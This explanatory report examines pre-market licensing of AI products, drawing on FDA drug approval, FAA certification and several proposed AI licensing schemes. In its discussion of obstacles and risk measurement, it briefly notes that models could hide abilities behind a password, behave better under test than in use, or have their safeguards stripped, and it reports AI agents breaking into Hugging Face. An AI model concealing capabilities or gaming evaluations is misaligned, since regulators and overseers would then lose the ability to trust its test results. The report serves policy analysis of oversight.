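# Pre-market licensing of AI products: safety assessment, field testing, explainability review and approval

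## What is a pre-market licence, and how does it differ from other regulation?

Under pre-market licensing, a company may not release a product until a regulator has approved it. Dozens of national and regional agencies apply this rule to medicines, the best known being the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2023, a fair number of scholars, legislators and AI companies have proposed something similar for AI. Some want it for the most capable general-purpose models (frontier models), others for products whose mistakes can injure people. OpenAI was an early supporter. It told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an office of the US Commerce Department, that it favoured licensing for future generations of the most capable models, according to NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024).

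A full licensing regime would require a product to go through a safety assessment, a field test and an explainability review. The regulator would then decide whether to grant a licence and on what conditions. The applicant, the company seeking the licence, would supply most of the evidence.

### Testing joined to a veto

Licensing does not have to involve testing. A city can cap the number of taxi licences without testing any taxis. People who ask for an "FDA for AI" usually mean something narrower, which *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls approval regulation. Under this definition, the regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing the product. The regulator then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all of that step, part of it or none.

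Testing rules can also exist without a veto. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government. It gave no office the power to stop a release because of those results.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two powers strengthen each other. An agency whose approval firms need before they can sell a product is much better able to set the rules for testing than one that only receives test reports and has to rely on what firms send it. It also has a reason to check the tests, because it can't base its decision on a botched trial.

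The veto also changes how much firms test. Firms are usually willing to launch on less evidence than the regulator wants. Suppose a firm would launch once it was 70% sure that a product was safe enough, but the regulator requires 95% (both figures are made up). To get from 70% to 95%, the firm has to run experiments it would otherwise have skipped. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of such a regime lies in the experiments, not in the agency's decision. Hiring faster reviewers would therefore save an applicant relatively little, and large savings would have to come from requiring less evidence.

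Firms also return to the regulator with new products. A drug company earns more from its newest products than from older ones, partly because of patents, so it needs the regulator's good opinion when it submits the next one. AI developers replace their models every few months and seem at least as dependent on their next approval, though patents matter less to them. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI yet meets the conditions under which approval regulation works well, but their account of the incentives doesn't depend on the product being a drug.

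### Who must prove what, and when

| Form of regulation | Who must show what | When |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-market licence | The applicant shows the regulator, through required tests, that the product is safe enough | Before release |
| Registration | The company tells an authority that it and its product exist; it need not show that the product is safe | Usually before or at release |
| Disclosure | The company reports or publishes facts, such as test results, and leaves others to judge them | Whenever the rule says |
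| Audit | An auditor checks the product or the company against set criteria | Often after release |
| Conformity assessment | The maker, or sometimes an outside body, shows that the product meets legal requirements | Before release |
| Liability | An injured person shows a court that the product or the company's conduct caused the harm | After the harm |
| Licensing of persons | An engineer or a user shows a professional body that he or she is competent | Before practising |

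When nobody knows whether a product is safe, a pre-market licence requirement keeps it off the market, whereas liability and post-release audits let it stay on sale while someone other than the company looks for evidence. NTIA quotes three advocacy groups that want the burden of proof moved to companies for this reason: "companies should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful."

Conformity assessment, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, comes closest to a licence because it also happens before release. But the maker often carries out the assessment itself, against requirements that others have already written. In those cases, no official reviews the evidence for the particular product and decides whether to allow its release. Much of the debate about how safe a product must be then takes place among the people who write the standards.

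Professional licensing regulates people rather than products. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes that only licensed engineers may build commercial AI products. They would need training and a test of competence, and they could lose their livelihood for careless work. She opens with the AI tools rushed out for COVID-19, some of which went from design to hospital use within four weeks. Reviewers later found the tools useless or worse. A product licence would have kept them out of hospitals if the tests were good enough. Sharma's scheme acts earlier, on the people who chose the bad data used to build the tools. However, a competent engineer can still build a harmful product, and her scheme does not require anyone to approve the product.

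These forms can be combined, as they long have been in medicine. The FDA decides which drugs may go on sale, state boards decide who may prescribe them, and an injured patient can still sue.

### How the FDA approves a drug

Most proposals for AI licensing borrow from the FDA's treatment of drugs. (Strictly, US law has the agency "approve" drugs and "approve or clear" devices. It keeps the word "license" for biologics, which come from living organisms, as Congressional Research Service's *Medical Product Regulation* (2023) explains.)

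The company faces its first FDA review before it tests the drug on people. After laboratory and animal tests, it files an application to begin human trials, with the animal data, the trial plan, the lead investigator's qualifications and the written consent of a review board that protects the participants. The trials may start if the FDA raises no objection within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. The agency can also impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial, for reasons such as unreasonable risk to volunteers or too little information about the risks. Holds are rare, and more often the agency sends comments meant to improve the trial.

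FDA's *Step 3* gives the typical size, length and pass rate of each phase of human trials. Phase 1 takes several months and tests what dose people can tolerate, using 20 to 100 people who are often healthy. About 70% of drugs go on to phase 2, in which up to several hundred patients take the drug for up to two years. Only a third of those drugs reach phase 3, which tests whether the drug works in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. Phase 3 also supplies most of the safety data, since rarer side effects tend to appear only in larger groups. Between 25 and 30% of drugs pass this phase, so about 6 or 7 of every 100 that enter human trials pass all three. The FDA need not reject the rest itself, since after each phase the company considers whether the drug is still worth the investment, knowing what the agency will want to see.

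A drug that passes testing moves to a new drug application, which contains the trial results, the formula, the manufacturing process, the disease and patients the drug is for, and the proposed label. The FDA takes 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review. Its staff then assess whether the benefits outweigh the risks in the proposed use, whether the label is right, and whether the factory can make the drug consistently. A standard review lasts about ten months and a priority review about six. The agency then either approves the drug or sends a complete response letter listing the deficiencies, as Hemophilia Federation of America's *What is a Drug, as Defined by the FDA?* describes.

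Drug approval can carry conditions, such as further trials or limits on distribution. These conditions are the weak part of the system, because the regulator has much less to withhold once a drug is on sale. Five years on, companies had fulfilled 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised for drugs approved in 2008, according to a count that Carpenter and Ezell cite. Manufacturers must also report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, and companies recall as many as a thousand prescription drugs a year, mostly of their own accord or at the FDA's request, according to AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment*.

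The standard of evidence has changed too. The FDA long interpreted the law as requiring two convincing phase 3 trials. In February 2026 two of its leaders, Prasad and Makary (2026), made one trial plus confirming evidence the default in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. Practice had already changed by then. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 new drugs were most often approved on the basis of one study. Anyone who wants to copy the FDA therefore needs to specify which period's standard they mean.

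Pre-market drug licensing in the United States took decades to develop. The 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act banned adulterated and misbranded drugs, but the government could inspect and remove products only after they went on sale. Vaccines had been subject to something like pre-market licensing since 1902. In 1938 Congress required proof that a drug was safe before it could be sold, and in 1962, after thalidomide had caused deaths and birth defects in Europe, it also required proof that the drug worked. Carpenter and Ezell stress that crises alone did not produce these requirements. Pharmacology, statistics and the clinical trial had to mature before a regulator could demand much of them.

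The FDA sorts medical devices by risk into three classes, which PolicyRisk describes. Most class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. The maker of a class II device, such as an X-ray system, typically shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Only class III devices, which include pacemakers and replacement heart valves, need full approval with clinical data. Sorting by risk in this way partly answers a common complaint about AI licensing. The group Engine told NTIA that licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around large companies. This concern is reasonable, since the fixed cost of a trial is a heavier burden for a small firm than for a large one, but it applies much less to products that never need a trial. NTIA also thought it impractical to require certification of every AI system.

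### The four stages in one example

Suppose a company has built an AI system that renews routine prescriptions. A patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for three years opens an app and answers questions about side effects and new medicines. The system either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. This example is invented, but Utah has a similar pilot with a firm named Doctronic. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

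For the safety assessment, the applicant would submit a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The applicant would have to specify exactly which drugs and patients that use covers, and how many renewals may pass before a doctor sees the patient. The applicant would also list what could go wrong (a missed drug interaction, an outdated dose, somebody using another person's pill bottle) and provide test results for each item. The regulator could let the field test begin, limit it to fewer drugs, or hold it until the applicant had run the missing tests.

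Doctronic's proposal, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), shows what a regulator might send back for more evidence. The company cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Its chief executive co-authored the study and, more importantly, urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-standing prescription. A regulator with a veto could ask for the same comparison on renewals, and perhaps separately for vitamin D and the blood thinner apixaban, both on Doctronic's list of drugs.

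For the field test, the applicant would submit a plan (how many patients, who supervises, what would halt the test) and later the results. In Utah, doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they check afterwards, and from then on they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic sends the state monthly figures, including how often doctors agree with the AI. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) says the company must demonstrate consistent safety in one phase before the next begins. The review plan lists the measures but sets no pass marks for them, so the office will have to judge what counts as consistent. A licensing regulator would do better to set the pass marks in advance. It could then decide whether the test may widen, must run longer or must stop.

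After about three months, the pilot was still in its first phase, with no serious incident on record, and the worst disagreements between the AI and doctors were rated "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to trick the system. After five months, the AI's decisions broadly matched doctors' judgment, but the sample was small and the doctors were Doctronic's own, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has since started an independent review.

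In the explainability review, the applicant would submit a sample of the system's decisions with the reasons it gave, and evidence that those reasons are faithful, meaning that they describe what produced the decisions. If the system refuses a prescription renewal and cites a poor kidney test, the applicant could change only that result and see whether the system still refuses. Doctronic promises to log every decision point, which lets a reviewer retrace the steps but doesn't by itself show whether a stated reason produced the decision. The regulator could accept the explanations, ask for a version that a pharmacist can use, or limit the system to drugs for which a doctor can check the reasons quickly.

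In the last step, the applicant would submit everything from the earlier steps, along with a proposed label, a plan for monitoring after release and a list of changes it expects to make. The regulator could then grant a full licence, grant a provisional licence that permits release within limits while more evidence comes in, return the file with a list of deficiencies, or refuse. It could still restrict or withdraw a licence after granting it.

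Utah's arrangement has some of these features. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension, and the state can end it at any time for any reason. But the agreement is written as "regulatory mitigation only" and disclaims any approval of the product. Utah promised not to enforce certain rules, chiefly the one that reserves renewals for licensed professionals, but patients can still sue. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment, and that the state had gone ahead without consulting the board. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

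It is unclear which regulator the hypothetical applicant would have to approach. States license people who practise medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices and some software. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told IT Brief UK that Doctronic's system could fall under state regulation because it functions as a practitioner when it renews prescriptions.

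## What licensing schemes have been designed for AI?

The lawyer Andrew Tutt published "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017, and several more detailed schemes have followed. Tutt compared black-box algorithms, whose workings are hard to follow from outside, to complex drugs, and thought dangerous algorithms could easily cause crises like those in the FDA's history. In a passage reproduced in AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), he called for lawmakers to learn from that history instead of repeating it.

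The idea is still gaining supporters and variants. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for FDA-style approval of AI in October 2026. Llopis, Prastacos and Vonortas (2026) propose review boards that would classify a new system's risk by finding the earlier case it most resembles. Legislators would then not have to list every risky product in advance, but a board would have little precedent for judging the first system of a new kind.

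Three other designs are detailed enough to compare. They differ mostly on whether the licence should be required for a system with a particular use or for the general-purpose model underneath it.

### Licensing a use or licensing a model

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes licensing AI systems that have high-risk uses. It takes its definition of high risk from the draft EU AI Act, which covered AI in products such as cars, lifts and medical devices, and in eight areas including hiring, policing and border control. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider would have to show in a written justification that the system meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. A public authority would evaluate the justification and decide whether to authorise the system. The justification, or at least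 a summary, would be public, and the authority would return to it whenever it reconsidered the risks.

The appropriateness requirement makes this scheme broader than a safety test. Malgieri and Pasquale think a licensing authority should keep some practices off the market altogether, and they mention software that is supposed to recognise criminals by their faces. A developer could make this software more secure, and perhaps more accurate, and still fail to justify using it.

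Malgieri and Pasquale also argue that a regulator that acts only after release can do harm whichever way it decides. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. They think the authority was right, but many users had come to depend on the products and were distressed to lose them. If the companies had needed a licence, the authority could have raised its objections before anyone depended on the products. The argument is good but limited, because an authority that withdraws a licence after two years faces the same choice. Malgieri and Pasquale also suggest starting with the largest companies, perhaps with systems that already affect more than a million people, which are the systems people are most likely to depend on already.

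The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Stein and Dunlop, proposes requiring approval for foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Stein and Dunlop interviewed 20 experts and studied how the FDA reviews medical software in its riskiest class. They want foundation models approved because a flaw in one model can reach every product that uses it. In critical areas, the product itself would also need approval from the existing agency for that sector. A hospital chatbot might therefore need two approvals, one for its model and one for its use in hospitals.

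Under this scheme the developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, document the model and its data, test the model's capabilities and submit to an outside audit. The developer would also list the changes it and others were likely to make to the model later. Stein and Dunlop suggest that regulators consider testing in real-world conditions as well. They admit that the FDA's methods fit devices with narrow uses and may miss systemic risks or unexpected capabilities, so a regulator of AI might need to rely more on monitoring after release.

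*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes licensing AI models but leaves products built on them to other rules. A company would need permission before training any model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations), and again before releasing it.

The AI Now Institute, which takes no position on whether the United States needs an AI agency, thinks the FDA's approach works best for finished products. The FDA can test a drug because it knows what the drug is for, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, let alone test whether it is safe and effective in each. For these models, AI Now suggests looking to financial regulators, who deal with risks to a whole system, and requiring developers to document their models at least well enough for someone to evaluate the products built on them.

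Salvador responds that a regulator of products would come too late if someone stole a model straight after training, and would never see a model that a company used only internally. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different harms. A hospital regulator is well placed to catch a chatbot that recommends wrong doses, but it can do nothing about a stolen model. Stein and Dunlop's two gates deal with both harms but require two approvals.

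| Scheme | Safety assessment | Field test | Explainability review | Licence | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malgieri and Pasquale | The provider shows that the system meets five requirements | Not among the five requirements | Not among the five requirements | A public authority authorises the system on the basis of a written justification | The authority reconsiders the risks periodically |
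| Ada Lovelace Institute | Capability tests, risk assessment and an outside audit | Regulators should consider testing in real-world conditions | No gate; product makers explain the system's main parameters to users | One gate for the model and another for high-risk uses | Incident reports, an ombudsman and a duty to suspend harmful models |
| *Certified Safe* | Predictions before training and agreed experiments after it | None before release | None | One permission to train and another to release | Repeated tests, incident reports and inspections |

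None of the three schemes makes explainability a separate condition of approval. Malgieri and Pasquale would have a company justify why it should be allowed to sell a system, which is different from explaining why the system refused somebody a loan. Stein and Dunlop want product makers to give users accessible explanations, but as a duty to disclose and not as a test that a product can fail. Salvador seems to doubt that developers could pass such a test. If a model turns out more capable than its developer predicted, Salvador thinks the developer may be unable to say why, and would let it win back the regulator's confidence by correctly predicting the next results, which the regulator can at least check. Anyone who wants an explainability review will have to add it to these schemes and define what counts as passing.

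### *Certified Safe*, gate by gate

Salvador bases the scheme mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration, perhaps within the Department of Energy, would handle certification.

While a model is still being planned, the company consults the regulator informally and reports how much computing power it plans to use. A model below the threshold usually leaves the process at this stage, although the regulator can keep it in if it is only slightly below the threshold or has an unusual design.

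To begin training, the company needs a training authorisation. In its application, it describes the model's design and data, the training timetable, the safety measures and the security of the data centre. It also predicts, with a margin of error, how well the model will perform at set points during training. A board of independent experts and senior officials checks the application. The company has good reason to predict honestly, because if it predicts too much capability, it has to pay for safeguards it doesn't need, and if it predicts too little, the board may pause the run. Security matters this early because a trained model is essentially one large file, and a thief who copies it has almost everything the company spent hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

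During training, the company tests saved versions of the model and compares the results with its predictions. If the results fall outside the margin, the company has to revise its predictions and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. In Salvador's extreme example, a model already matches the best in the world after a third of its training, and the board can stop the run.

Meanwhile the regulator and the company agree on a list of requirements for the finished model, called the certification basis, and a plan of experiments to show whether the model meets each one. The regulator leads on the list and the company on the plan. In aviation, such lists are very specific. An airliner's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard ones. For an AI model, the list might set a maximum rate of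 harmful answers on a standard bias test. If the model turned out to be able to browse the web by itself, the regulator might add a condition that it obey websites' instructions to automated visitors. The requirements also depend on the planned use, so a model for the company's own staff might face fewer bias tests than a public one.

Once the regulator has accepted the list, the plan and the trained model, the company runs the experiments, using whatever techniques bring out the model's worst behaviour. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, ideally without telling the company which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the company can offer more evidence, change the model or request permission for a different use. Salvador expects companies to prefer the last option, because changing the model would mean repeating many of the tests.

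If the board is satisfied, the regulator issues a certificate that states where and how the company may release the model and gives instructions for keeping it safe. The certificate doesn't need regular renewal, but the company must keep testing the model as new techniques appear, report any harm and admit inspectors. The regulator can fine the company or withdraw the certificate.

This process has no real counterpart to a clinical trial. The public first uses the model after the company has its certificate, so problems that appear only among large numbers of users would emerge after the regulator had given up most of its leverage. The scheme allows certificates for limited releases, so the regulator could probably add a trial by requiring one of those first.

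It also doesn't test whether the model is beneficial. The AI Now Institute considers this a general weakness of AI policy and thinks the main lesson from the FDA is to judge safety and efficacy together. A regulator can accept severe side effects from a cancer drug because it knows how many patients the drug helps. Without similar evidence about an AI system, it can't judge which risks are worth taking. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can't provide this evidence because its purpose is to find faults. AI Now wants developers to state what problem a system addresses and to measure its benefits to society as well as its profits. This is another reason to license products instead of general-purpose models, whose makers rarely make claims specific enough to test. Malgieri and Pasquale's accuracy requirement would partly address efficacy.

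### The obstacles that Salvador concedes

Salvador grades twelve obstacles to the scheme and thinks five need much more work. Two of the five are that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements, or how to show reliably that a model meets each one. The other three are secret or substituted releases, a threshold that goes out of date, and delays that could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI.

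A developer could get one model certified and release another, or train a model to hide its abilities from anyone who doesn't enter a password. Volkswagen did something similar when it put software into 11 million cars that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Regulators learned this in 2015 only when an employee disobeyed supervisors and told them. Salvador therefore wants protection and rewards for whistleblowers, as well as technical ways to verify that the released model is the certified one.

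Salvador recommends the FAA's methods partly because American commercial aviation had suffered only two deaths since 2010, but that count leaves out the 346 people who died in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Salvador recounts that, despite the FAA's detailed certification process, Boeing had persuaded the agency to waive a requirement for the aircraft and had concealed what it knew about unsafe systems.

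The threshold goes out of date because training gets cheaper. In 2024 it cost more than $150 million to train a model with the capabilities the threshold implied. A projection that Salvador cites puts the cost at $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030. The regulator would then need a lower threshold to catch dangerous models but a higher one to avoid licensing everyone with a few chips. Salvador suggests several tiers with increasing scrutiny, which would ease the problem but not remove it.

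Critics of licensing object most strongly to delay. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, call an FDA for algorithms a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation." Salvador replies that the gates follow the steps developers already take, and that regulators get faster with practice, as the FDA did when its median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But a faster review wouldn't make the experiments cheaper. Salvador also assumed that developers release a new generation every year or two. They now replace models every few months, so a delay of the same length sets them back more.

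Secret training, one of the obstacles that Salvador considered minor, has become a bigger obstacle since 2024. It seemed easy to detect partly because Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required the owners of large computing clusters to report them. Large training runs still need enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide, but a licensing law would now have to include its own reporting requirement.

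### What makes approval work for drugs

Carpenter and Ezell identify the conditions that allow the FDA to do its job and ask whether frontier AI meets them. They find problems with every condition, some worse than others.

Drug regulators know what they are regulating because a molecule is the same in the laboratory, the trial and the pharmacy, and the law defines what counts as a new drug. The experiences of thousands of patients are therefore evidence about the same product. But developers and their customers keep altering AI models by training them further or connecting them to other software, and any of these changes can alter the risks. If one version causes an accident, the regulator may not know what this implies for the others. Stein and Dunlop's list of expected changes would help only with changes that someone had anticipated.

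AI models also differ from drugs in the risk they pose before release. A drug that fails its trials usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased model or build a similar one. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval for some kinds of development, as Salvador's training gate would require.

The regulator also needs to know whom it is regulating. Drug companies are easy to identify because development is expensive, patents give them a reason to come forward, and each application names a sponsor. The main developers of foundation models are also well known, at least for now. The companies that put those models into products are harder to oversee. Their choices can affect safety, but they often lack the staff to test thoroughly and the information that the original developer doesn't share. Cheaper training could also bring in many small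 developers. Salvador thinks the number of firms will stay manageable because a single frontier model may cost $1 billion to train by 2027. Both predictions could be right, since frontier models can remain expensive to train while matching the capabilities of older ones becomes cheap.

Carpenter and Ezell think measuring risk is perhaps the biggest difficulty. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers know to look for liver damage, have good ways to measure it and can estimate its probability from large samples. With AI, experts can name some harms but can't estimate their probability, and there may be other harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial institutions underwent before the 2008 crisis. Those tests failed because they didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teamers, too, mostly look for problems they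 can already imagine, and an advanced model might behave better during a test than in use.

Salvador replies that a regulator might manage without exact probabilities. The FAA can require that a commercial space launch cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties, but no one can calculate such a figure for an AI model. A regulator could instead require a developer to reduce each risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and refuse any model whose risks were clearly unacceptable. This seems sensible for harms that experts can describe but not quantify. It doesn't help with harms that nobody has thought of, and Salvador agrees that these make it hard to write a complete list of requirements.

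Another condition is that the regulator can see whether the company has done its tests. Hospitals, funders and statisticians take part in drug trials, and the FDA knows which drugs are under study, yet companies still leave many important trials unreported. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers with no outsider present, and may not write down everything it finds. Oversight is much closer in banking, where US regulators follow hundreds or even thousands of indicators for each large bank every quarter, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. AI is easier to check than drugs in one respect, which Salvador's scheme uses. A regulator with access to the model can repeat many of the company's tests in far less time than it would take to repeat a clinical trial.

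Finally, a ban has to keep unapproved products off the market. For drugs, people outside the FDA do much of this work. Insurers generally pay only for recognised treatments, doctors have professional duties to their patients, and drug enforcement agencies pursue illegal production. The AI Now Institute considers these people a second line of defence and finds little like it in AI. An employer who buys software to screen job applicants has no such duty to the applicants, who may not know the software exists. Some developers might also avoid approval by training models in secret or in another country. A government could detect a large training run from the computing power it needs, but only with access to the data centre. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters much more for AI than for drugs, since harm from a model released in one country could spread to others.

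### Can regulators create the missing conditions?

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval of frontier AI may not exist yet, but they insist that their analysis is not an "impossibility result." Whether AI meets the conditions is an empirical question, and the answer can change, partly because of what regulators do. For example, drug trials are visible today partly because the law requires companies to tell the FDA about drugs under study.

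Lighter rules could have similar effects for AI. Companies that must file reports tend to set up departments to write them, which makes the companies easier to observe. Registration would require officials to define which models it covers, and incident reports would help them work out which harms to test for. None of this requires the power to block a product, but a regulator that later gained that power would know better how to use it.

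Testing can also improve. In some areas of medicine, the FDA now approves drugs based on surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about. A company might show that a cancer drug shrinks tumours without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Researchers still argue about how far to trust such measures, but they exist only because researchers have long studied which measurements go with which outcomes. An AI regulator would need similar knowledge about its tests. At present, it would often not know how much less harm to expect from a model with a better score.

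Countries can also learn from each other, and this can raise standards. European regulators long demanded less evidence for drugs than the FDA did. Europe then moved towards the American standard, although one might have expected companies to use the gap to push American standards down. Many observers now consider European drug regulation the stricter of the two.

It is unclear whether the science has to come before the power to refuse approval. Pharmacology and statistics had to mature before drug approval could work well, but Carpenter and Ezell also credit the FDA with prompting some of the research. The AI Now Institute puts more weight on the FDA's role in prompting research, following the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If that holds for AI, a government that waits for reliable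 tests before requiring approval may wait a long time, because developers have too little reason to produce them. This supports starting licensing with products whose benefits and harms doctors or engineers already know how to measure. The argument is weaker for frontier models, because a regulator might demand evidence that no one can yet supply and then have to refuse every model or lower its demands.

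Gradual learning is also risky if early harms are hard to reverse. The 1938 drug law followed the deaths of more than 100 people who had taken Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine whose maker had tested its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. As Salvador describes, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered the remaining 234 gallons, and Congress could then change the law. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that the most severe AI risks could create conditions that are hard to escape. They accept that this may be a reason to start with stricter rules, even though regulators would be writing them with less experience than the FDA had.

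## Which AI products would need a licence, and when would a changed product need a new one?

A licensing law could cover products according to their use, the computation used to train them, or what they can do in tests. The EU's AI Act applies a list of uses to AI systems and a computation threshold to general-purpose models. Both are fairly easy to check, but neither measures danger closely.

### Use, computation or capability

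Malgieri and Pasquale adopted the draft Act's list of high-risk uses for their own scheme. A company can usually tell whether the list applies to it before writing any code, which is the main advantage of this method.

The list includes some systems that hardly need a licence. For example, a warehouse might rank job applicants with a small decision tree, learned from past records, that uses only forklift certificates and available hours. The tree fits on one page, so the employer can check every branch. The system still counts as high-risk because it evaluates job applicants. The Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks, but not systems that profile people. Companion chatbots such as Replika aren't on the list, although Italy's regulator thought Replika harmful enough to block.

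General-purpose models fit the list of high-risk uses badly because they have no single use. In December 2022 the EU's member states proposed high-risk duties for any general-purpose system that someone might put to a high-risk use. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a provider could have avoided these duties by excluding all such uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith. The final AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

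Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (word fragment) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a third of the threshold. Yet V3 beat Llama 3.1 on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported, and a month later DeepSeek turned it into R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. The stricter rules therefore covered the weaker model but not the stronger one. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a provider can argue that a model above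 it is harmless, but either way someone must first find out what the model can do.

A threshold based on measured capability would track the danger more closely. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model whose maker had thought it too dangerous for general release five months earlier (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A capability threshold would apply to both models equally, whatever their training had cost.

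But attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with another lab's model, but the model's guardrails got in the way. Fortune (2026) reported that it ended up using an open model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. A strict cyber threshold could have kept such a model from the defenders. A capability threshold would also miss a crude CV-screening program that rejects qualified disabled applicants, because the program's capabilities would fall below it. And a regulator can measure capability only once a model exists, which is too late to decide whether to allow the training.

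A law could use the three measures for different purposes: planned computation to decide which training runs the regulator should ask about, capability tests to decide which models need a licence, and a list of uses to decide which products need one. Kretschmer and colleagues would rather avoid most of this sorting. They doubt that legislators can work backwards from every harm such a versatile technology might cause, and they would rely mainly on liability, shared between developers and deployers according to where the harm came from. Harmless systems would then need much less paperwork, but a court can usually act only after somebody has been hurt.

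### Who would apply for what

Under drug law, the company that prepares and submits the application for approval is called the sponsor. Carpenter and Ezell note that another company may have discovered the molecule. AI products could have sponsors too, but it is harder to say what each sponsor's licence should cover.

Take the prescription-renewal system from the start of this report, and suppose that its maker built it on another company's general-purpose model. The developer updates the model every month. The maker fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of data), connects it to pharmacy records and sells the result to hundreds of clinics. If every version at every clinic needed a licence, the regulator would drown in applications. If only the model needed one, the regulator would learn nothing about prescriptions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal for two gates suggests a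 split along these lines:

| Event | Who applies | What the application covers |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the model | The developer | The model's capabilities and safeguards |
| The maker builds the renewal system | The maker | The whole system in its stated use |
| A clinic uses the system as instructed | Nobody | Nothing, but the clinic reports failures |
| A clinic uses it to start new prescriptions | The clinic, or the maker on its behalf | The new use |
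| The maker fine-tunes the model again | The maker, unless an approved change plan covers it | The changed system |
| The developer replaces the model | The developer, and the maker if it adopts the replacement | The new model, and the system running on it |

The EU's drafters followed a similar principle and gave each duty to whoever was best placed to deal with the risk. Providers are responsible for development, users must follow the instructions, and anyone who substantially modifies a system takes on a provider's duties.

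The maker in this example may know too little about the model to write a good application, because developers keep much of the necessary information secret. The FDA addresses this problem by letting a supplier submit confidential details in a master file, which an applicant can refer to without seeing. An AI developer could file its test results and the model's known weaknesses in the same way, and every company that builds on the model could then rely on that file.

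It is harder to decide when a fine-tuned model should need a new licence. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification took more than a third of the original training computation. This spares thousands of small companies from a provider's obligations. But according to the House Homeland Security Committee, someone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, which must be far less than a third of what it took to train. A better rule would probably depend on what the modification did, so that removing safeguards, adding tools or changing the intended use would require an application however little computation it took.

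### When an update needs a new licence

The EU's code of practice requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it has gained new tools. But the developer judges what is material, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day. By March it may be able to do much more, although the company could call each daily change trivial.

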